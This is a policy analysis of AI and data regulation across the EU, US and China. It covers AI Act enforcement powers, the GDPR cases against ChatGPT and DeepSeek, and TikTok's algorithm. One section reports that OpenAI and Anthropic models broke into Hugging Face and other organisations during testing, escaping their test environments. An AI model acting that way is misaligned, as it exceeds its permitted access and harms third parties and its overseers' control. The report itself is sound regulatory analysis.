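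Kaplan was right that the code contains details that the Act does not, including the five-day deadline. But the Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way, and the Commission warned that it might ask them for more information.

According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, the codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and signing one creates no presumption that a company obeys the law. A company that breaks a promise in the code does not automatically break the Act. California's SB 53 is stricter in this respect, because it makes a large developer's own framework enforceable. However, a developer can rewrite its own framework, which no single company can do with the European code.

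### The Commission's powers

In the first year that the duties on general-purpose models applied, the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. European authorities had to rely on companies' cooperation. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, said that from August companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

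The Commission will usually begin with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to check compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a refusal is enough for a fine, even if the company has broken no other rule. An incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

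The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can use its own staff or independent experts. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let officials ask for the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. Officials can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what they test.

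Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must find an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

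Under Anthropic's draft bill, the US government would have to persuade a judge before it blocked a model. In the EU, the Commission decides and the company can then go to court, so it could lose months of sales because of an order that judges later annul.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct to issue the fine, or five years from the end of the conduct if it is continuous. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

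Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the cap is €1.2 billion, or about eleven days of sales. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is only €6 million, so the cap is €15 million, or 7.5 per cent of turnover.

The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The Act gives small companies a lower ceiling for most other fines, but not for these. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate and take into account a company's commitments under the Code of Practice.

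### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The EU added a 38-person enforcement team to its AI Office that day, according to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. Earlier in the year the office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

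OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that officials judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name the providers. The panel held a special meeting that day on models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

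The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Officials asked, for example, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a second round, they asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. On 25 November, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that both companies had answered both rounds, with the last replies arriving the day before. He would not say how many incidents they had reported.

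On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and could decide that month or in January. It had opened none by 6 December. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

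If the Commission opened proceedings, the main change would be that it was considering a fine, since it can already demand documents and evaluate models. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. If the Commission found no grounds for a fine, it would have to close the case with a formal decision, though it could reopen the case if a company had misled it.

California moved faster, suing OpenAI in November while the Commission was still collecting answers. But California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, whereas the company has answered the Commission twice. The threat of a fine for an incomplete reply may have encouraged OpenAI to cooperate, but it is too early to tell because the Commission has not said whether the replies were complete.

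### The research exemption

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of an AI model before its developer puts it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before their release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing.

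Article 2(6) is less useful to OpenAI and Anthropic. It exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory that builds a model only to study how models learn could rely on this exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic would have difficulty using it for a model they intended to sell, though perhaps not for one they built purely for research.

A Commission official, whom Euronews did not name, took a middle position, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. On this view, the Act can apply to the Hugging Face incident because the platform serves customers in the EU.

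The official's argument fits the purpose of the law better than its wording. Under the Act, a company puts a model on the market when, in the course of its business, it first supplies the model for others to distribute or use. OpenAI was not supplying its model to Hugging Face when the model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, also finds the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use blurred, and calls for clearer guidance.

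Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's development. That requirement would make little sense if Article 2(8) exempted everything before release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model's life from the start of its main training run. The safety chapter that OpenAI and Anthropic signed also commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

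The companies could reply that the duty begins only when they release a model, even if they must then consider risks that arose earlier. Both readings are reasonable, since the companies' follows the plain words of the exemption and the Commission's gives effect to the word "development" in Article 55. Neither the guidelines nor the code can override the Act, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what it means.

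Whether the exemption in Article 2(8) applies may depend on which models did the hacking. It covers only activity before release, so a company testing a model that it already sells would have trouble using it. Two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face, and the exemption could apply to one but not the other. The Commission could also avoid part of the dispute by treating the hacking as evidence that the companies' safety procedures for their released models were inadequate. Its question about how they had changed their risk assessments would help it make that case.

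The companies may also have a defence based on timing. Both disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission could answer that the duties were already in force, and that any weakness in the companies' procedures continued after that date. A fine for a misleading answer given in the autumn would not raise this problem.

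If the companies' broad reading of the exemption is correct, the EU's main safety duties start too late to deal with a model that causes harm before anyone can buy it. China's generative AI rules have a similar gap because they exempt research and internal use. SB 53, though milder in most other ways, explicitly requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

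### What the Digital Omnibus changed

EU legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems while the AI Office was preparing to enforce those on general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The Commission has proposed a separate omnibus that would change the GDPR.

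| Rules | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

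The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties apply some months after it decided that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced this flexible start with fixed dates, which companies can plan around more easily.

Some changes reduce the burden on companies. The Act used to require them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now requires only that they take measures to support that understanding. The definition of "safety component" is also narrower, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk for that reason. AI in machinery moves almost entirely to a separate machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028.

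Other changes make the law stricter. The new ban covers systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It also applies when a developer could foresee that users would make such images and did not take reasonable precautions.

The AI Office also gained wider authority over finished products. With some exceptions, it now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover to make it cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day. The duties on general-purpose models still apply from their original dates.

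### The dispute over the delay

Critics argue that the EU gave up its standards just before they would have started to protect people. For sixteen more months, an employer can use software that has not met the Act's requirements on bias and human oversight to reject applicants, although discrimination and privacy laws still apply. Companies that prepared for 2026 have spent money that slower competitors could save. A delay also encourages companies to lobby for another one, and gives governments abroad less reason to copy the Act.

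Delaying the high-risk duties also exempts more systems, because the duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start unless the developer later makes significant changes to its design. The omnibus clarifies that a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling identical units. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore escape most of the duties for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

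Supporters of the delay reply that the EU was not ready. The main reasons given in the omnibus are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their original deadline of April 2025. Virkkunen had opposed a delay before the Commission proposed one, though she insisted that the standards must be ready and the authorities in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

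Missing standards make it hard for a company to obey the law even when it wants to. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but a start-up selling a hiring tool cannot tell what error rate is acceptable. A large competitor can pay lawyers and auditors to make a defensible guess. Where a country has no national authority, the start-up cannot ask it for guidance and a rejected applicant cannot complain to it.

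But the duties could legally apply without the standards, which are voluntary. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission could also write substitute specifications if the standards were late. The problem was real, but European institutions and governments had caused much of it, and people affected by high-risk systems bear some of the consequences.

The choice of what to postpone supports the official explanation. Legislators delayed the high-risk duties, for which guidance was missing, but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged because companies already had a code to follow. If legislators had mainly wanted to please large American developers, who had lobbied against parts of the Act with US government support, they would probably have delayed the duties on general-purpose models. Missing standards do not explain the weaker rule on staff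 knowledge, which the omnibus justifies as a way to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones.

The omnibus calls on the Commission to have standards or other guidance ready before the new dates. The duties will start on those dates even if the Commission fails, unless legislators postpone them again.

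## European Union: data protection law applied to ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT more than three years before the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models. It relied on the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 to almost any use of information about an identifiable person. OpenAI changed its product within weeks. In January 2025 the Garante used the same law against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but the company replied that the GDPR did not apply to it.

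### How the rules fit a trained model

Suppose a woman in Turin once described her illness on a public forum under her own name, and an AI developer copied the forum into its training data. Article 6 of the GDPR requires the developer to have a legal basis for this. It cannot realistically get consent from everyone who appears on the web, and it has no contract with her. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires the developer to have a lawful interest, to need the data to pursue it, and to show that her interests do not outweigh its own. The last requirement depends on facts such as whether she could have expected this use, so a developer cannot be sure it meets the requirement before it trains the model.

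Article 9 of the GDPR also prohibits processing data on health, political opinions and other sensitive matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. Text from the open web contains a lot of such data.

The woman also has the right to see and correct her data and, in many cases, have it erased. A clinic can meet these requests by opening her file. But training a model on her posts slightly changes billions of parameters, none of which is a record of her. The model may still repeat what she wrote or make something up about her. Deleting the posts from the training data does not change the finished model, and retraining is expensive, so companies usually filter the model's answers instead. Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) therefore focuses on the period before training. According to its *Jahresbericht 2025*, an objection made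 in time must effectively keep a person's data out, and it generally remains valid if the company postpones the training and later does it differently.

Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. They are allowed only with explicit consent, under a specific law or when necessary for a contract. A chatbot's answer to a question is not such a decision. A bank can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells AI rankings of job applicants. It is harder to apply to the developer of the underlying model, who may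 not know that anyone uses it for hiring.

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to companies established in the EU and to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A chatbot aimed at Italian users is clearly covered. It is less clear whether the law covers a foreign developer that copies European websites but offers no service in Europe, because copying a page once is not obviously monitoring.

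### ChatGPT: restriction, changes and fine

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante read about it in the press and on 30 March temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. After the company offered to cooperate, the Garante agreed on 11 April to suspend the ban and set out the measures it expected, including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

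Within those weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training on their data and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It also offered to delete false statements about people, because it said it could not correct them. By accepting this, the Garante in effect conceded that the GDPR's right to correction did not work for a language model.

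The formal case took much longer. The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches in January 2024 and decided the case that November. The €15 million fine became public on 20 December, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had told people too little about how it used their data, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante. It also held that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign and ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was almost twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period.

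OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### Why the fine failed in court

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the regulator of the country where that office is located. That regulator becomes the lead authority and consults the others. A company with no EU office can face all the national regulators separately. OpenAI had no recognised EU office when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks earlier and imposed the fine almost nine months later.

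The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, and it had sent Ireland the parts of the file on continuing breaches. The judge rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority when a company sets up an EU office, unless a regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that a court should not have to examine the details of a breach to determine who may investigate it. Other national regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

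Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland's DPC can now pursue the alleged breaches. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects it to do so, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that the case "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?*, a summary of an article on the European Law Blog, questions whether Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there, since the DPC's power comes from that office. The judge did not explain how Ireland would acquire power over the earlier conduct. If Ireland cannot punish it, a company can launch a product unlawfully, open an office before any regulator finishes its case and escape a fine for the launch. The Court of Justice has not settled the point.

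Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but the Cross-Border Data Forum notes that by March 2026 no European regulator except the Garante had published a final decision on its launch. The Garante achieved much more with its temporary ban than with its fine. OpenAI immediately lost its Italian users, and the ban ended when the company cooperated. In terms of the four means of control, the Garante was directing one company at least as much as it was enforcing a general rule.

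### DeepSeek: the block and its limits

In January 2025, DeepSeek's app reached millions of people within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

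Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and opened a fuller investigation. The regulator's staff had found that the app was gone from the Italian stores, but that the website still worked and existing users could log in. The Garante concluded that the companies were offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply under Article 3(2)(a). It found several breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English, no clear legal basis for each use of data, no representative in the EU, and storage in China without the required safeguards.

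The Garante was right about the scope of the law. If removing an app were enough to leave a market, a company could keep serving the same people through its website without any duties to them under data protection law. But the order depended on DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company had no EU office or staff. The order also covered only the DeepSeek service, so anyone in Italy could still download the open-weight R1 model and run it on their own computer without sending data to China.

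A second Italian regulator, the competition authority AGCM, made narrower demands of DeepSeek and had more success. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not adequately warn users that its answers could be false, and closed it after the company made binding commitments, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, these included warnings in Italian during conversations on legal, medical and financial subjects, and an Italian translation of the terms of service. DeepSeek made these commitments even though it had told the other regulator that it was not in the Italian market. They suggest that both the company and AGCM expected Italians to go on using DeepSeek, although the Cross-Border Data Forum describes it as effectively excluded from Italy.

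In Germany, Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to withdraw its app, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so Article 46 required DeepSeek to provide other safeguards, such as rights that users could enforce in China, and it could not show that it did. Kamp could have fined the company but chose not to because she could not collect the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). TikTok, by contrast, has an Irish subsidiary, and the DPC fined it €530 million over its data transfers to China.

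On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both companies refused to remove it. Her office then planned to complain through the companies' internal procedures and, if that failed, to go to an out-of-court dispute body. The act requires a platform to examine such a report but not to agree with it. Two American companies therefore decided, at least at first, whether Germans could download a Chinese app that a German regulator considered unlawful.

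South Korea obtained more from DeepSeek, which changed its privacy policy after the country's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February 2025. The app then returned at the end of April. Taiwan and Australia mainly banned DeepSeek from government devices, which is easier to enforce because the state owns them. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, about a dozen European regulators have been investigating the company in parallel. Under the Rome ruling, DeepSeek could stop all of them from fining it by opening an EU office before they finish.

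### Training data: the Board's opinion and the Cologne ruling

Neither Italian case produced a court ruling on whether a company may train a model on personal data without consent. The most detailed guidance is Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board adopted in December 2024 at the DPC's request. It addresses three questions.

The GDPR does not cover a finished model itself if the model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded that a model can contain personal data even though it holds only numbers. To show that a model is anonymous, a developer must show that anyone using reasonably likely means would have only an insignificant chance of extracting a person's data from it, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must judge this case by case, for example from the results of attacks designed to make the model reveal its training data.

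The Board also accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if the developer passes the usual three-step test. A developer is more likely to pass if it leaves out sensitive websites, removes names, respects signals that an owner does not want a site copied, and gives people an easy way to object.

The last question is how unlawful training affects a model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may make later use unlawful too, and another company that adopts the model should check how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the breach does not affect later use. Regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or even the whole model. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, and regulators must first settle the difficult technical question of whether they are.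 The opinion does not analyse sensitive data or automated decisions.

A court considered similar arguments five months later. Meta had paused its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024, after the DPC intervened. It then added clearer notices, a better way to object and measures to remove identifying details, and set a new start date of 27 May 2025. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction.

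The court refused on 23 May. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and no equally effective, less intrusive way to do it. It found that the balance of interests favoured Meta, partly because the posts were already public, Meta removed direct identifiers such as email addresses, and adults could object or make their posts private. The court also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how large platforms combine a user's data across services, because Meta was not matching data about particular people.

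The court made this decision in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination, and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. Its reasoning is also stronger for Meta's users than for other people, because an account holder gets a notice and can object in the app, while someone who appears in a friend's public post may never learn about the training. Even so, both the DPC and the court had let a large company train on Europeans' data without consent.

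### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission wants to write this position into the GDPR. Its November 2025 proposal is part of a package that it expects to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Act amendments became law in July 2026, but the GDPR amendments have not. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the two must then agree on a text.

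| Subject | Commission's proposal | Treatment in the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and operating AI | New Article 88c confirms that companies can rely on legitimate interests | Opposed in April 2026, accepted in October as Article 88bis |
| Definition of personal data | Data would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person | Existing definition kept |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Easier to use for contracts, even if a human could decide | Change removed in the first draft |
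| Pseudonymised data, with names replaced by codes | Commission could set criteria for when it stops being personal | Power removed in the first draft |

The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. Under this exception, a developer who missed the forum posts by the woman in Turin would not automatically have broken the law, but would have to remove them once it found them. If removing them took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to prevent the model from revealing them.

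In the spring, the Council's draft explicitly opposed the new article on AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. That position was stricter than that of the EU's own data protection bodies, which had supported the idea in February on condition that legislators added safeguards. Six months later, the governments in the Council reversed their position and accepted the article.

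Supporters argue that the new article mostly confirms existing practice. Developers already rely on legitimate interests, but risk a regulator or court disagreeing after they have spent heavily on training. A clear rule would help small European developers most, since they cannot afford years of negotiation with the DPC as Meta could. Some supporters of reform think the Council gave away too much elsewhere. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council in June for moving many of the changes into non-binding recitals and future guidance from the Board, while expanding the Board's role.

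Privacy groups object most to the article on AI. The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls it "digital expropriation". Schrems argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft could use decades of stored data for almost any project with an AI component, and that European firms, with far less data and capital, would gain little. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package as a whole would weaken workers' data rights, and criticises the Commission for proposing it without a full impact assessment.

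Much depends on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of each group of people affected. KIberblick's summary of Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains that test, so a court could well rule that the test still applies. On noyb's reading, the law would decide the outcome in the company's favour from the start. The groups' objection on the right to refuse is stronger, because the Council's text protects people less than the Commission's draft did. The draft gave people an unconditional right to object to AI training. According to noyb, the Council's text merely refers to the existing right in Article 21, under which people must give reasons related to their own situation and a company can sometimes refuse.

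### Evidence on costs and benefits

Economists have studied the GDPR mainly by comparing companies or users it covers with similar ones it does not, before and after it took effect in May 2018. The study closest to AI, a 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Mert Demirer and colleagues, used records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After two years under the law, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than expected from the trend among the American firms. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data.

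In a 2022 NBER paper, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and launches of new ones fell by half. The missing launches may matter more than the deleted apps, because many of the deleted apps had few users and nobody can predict which new app will succeed. But the store was global, so the study has no clean comparison group, and other changes in the app business could explain part of the fall.

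The GDPR may also have helped large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the first weeks after the law took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer outside suppliers for services such as advertising and analytics. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, as websites dropped small ones and kept Google. The number of suppliers they used had recovered by the end of 2018.

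Some of the same figures are evidence of benefits, since a website that works with fewer outside firms also passes visitors' data to fewer of them. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz (2023) studied a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR, it could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the companies' loss. No one has put a convincing value on what the people who refused gained, because privacy has no market price and prevented harms leave no record, so the cost estimates cannot show whether the law was worth having.

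If the GDPR makes storing and processing data more expensive, as these results suggest, it probably makes training AI more expensive too, especially for small developers. The size of the effect could be very different, because the studies cover cookies, apps and business records from before ChatGPT, whereas AI developers copy text written by strangers and spend most of their money on chips and staff.

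There is less direct evidence on AI. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports one study of delays, and individual cases are consistent with its conclusion. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after questions from the DPC, and Meta's AI assistant reached Europeans about a year and a half after Americans. Such delays keep products from users who want them, but Meta used part of the time to improve its safeguards.

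David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment, comparing more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. In a later paper with over 36,000 users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban lasted only four weeks and many people evaded it, so researchers cannot use either result to estimate the effects of a permanent ban.

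## TikTok's recommendation algorithm under three jurisdictions

All three powers have tried to control the recommendation algorithm of the video app TikTok, which the app's Chinese creator, ByteDance, developed. In 2020 China began requiring a licence to export the algorithm. In 2024 the US Congress told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. EU regulators used data protection and platform law to change how TikTok operates, and left its ownership alone. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, but since January 2026 a joint venture with a majority of American owners has operated it for users in the United States.

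### What the algorithm does

TikTok opens on the "For You" page, a personalised stream of videos. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the algorithm tailors this page using every video a person watches, every account they follow and every comment they leave. In December 2021 the New York Times described an internal document with a simplified version of the formula. For each video, the software predicts the chance of a like, the chance of a comment and the viewing time, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It then shows the user the videos with the highest scores.

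Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and each second of viewing 0.1. A cooking video with a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 2 per cent chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 20 seconds scores 1 + 0.4 + 2 = 3.4. A protest video with half the chance of a like or a comment but an expected viewing time of 30 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.7, so it ranks first. If an engineer doubles the weight of a like, the cooking video scores 4.4 and the protest video 4.2, which reverses their order. Fewer people then see the protest video even though it hasn't been deleted, and the person who made it cannot tell why.

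Different people can hold four kinds of control over such a system. The owner of the intellectual property decides who may use the algorithm and on what terms. Whoever chooses the training data influences the predictions, since a model trained on Americans' viewing habits will produce different predictions from one trained on Indonesians'. Whoever writes the source code sets the formula, and could add a rule that lowers the score of every video on some subject. Retraining the model on new data would not remove that rule. Finally, the staff who run the service day to day install updates, remove videos that break the guidelines, and promote or demote others.

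### China's veto over a sale

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up everything it used to run TikTok in the United States. Two weeks later, on 28 August, China's commerce and science ministries added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The list did not name TikTok, but ByteDance develops and maintains the algorithm in China, so the company needed a licence to transfer it to an American buyer.

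Chinese officials used this power as leverage in trade talks. According to the Associated Press, negotiators had nearly finished a deal in April 2025 when ByteDance told the White House that China would not approve it until the two governments had discussed Trump's new tariffs. Under the eventual deal, ByteDance kept the algorithm and licensed it to the new American company for a fee that could reportedly reach half of that company's US profits. This avoided an outright sale of the algorithm, which Fortune (2026) notes would have needed Beijing's approval. China's technology export rules also cover licences, and Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for approving the deal.

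The Chinese government could therefore block a sale without owning the algorithm or telling ByteDance how to design it. The export rule gave it far more influence over the deal than its 1 per cent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary could. But the veto worked largely because Trump wanted to keep TikTok open. If he had been willing to let it close, China could still have blocked the algorithm's transfer to an American buyer, but TikTok would have lost the American market.

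### The American law and the free-speech objection

Federal courts blocked Trump's 2020 ban on transactions with ByteDance because it exceeded his emergency powers. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating a security agreement with the company without success. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which the Senate approved by 79 votes to 18.

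The act makes it illegal for companies such as app stores and hosting services to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States. The penalty is up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users. TikTok can avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the president to find that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app. This means ByteDance must hold a stake of less than 20 per cent. The president must also find that the American business has no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including "any cooperation" on the recommendation algorithm.

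TikTok and a group of its users argued that the act violated the First Amendment. They said a sale was impossible within the 270 days allowed, so the law would in effect shut down a platform where 170 million Americans speak and listen. They also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing.

A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in December 2024. Judge Douglas Ginsburg found that the act would survive even strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that limits speech, while Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan applied a more lenient test (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). Ginsburg accepted China's collection of data and its possible covert manipulation of content as justifications for the act. He wrote that the government had acted to protect free speech "from a foreign adversary nation" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

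The Supreme Court upheld the act on 17 January 2025 on narrower grounds. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found that Congress had targeted a foreign government's access to data rather than any particular message. The government therefore had to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The justices held that protecting the data of 170 million people met this test, and they did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive remedy.

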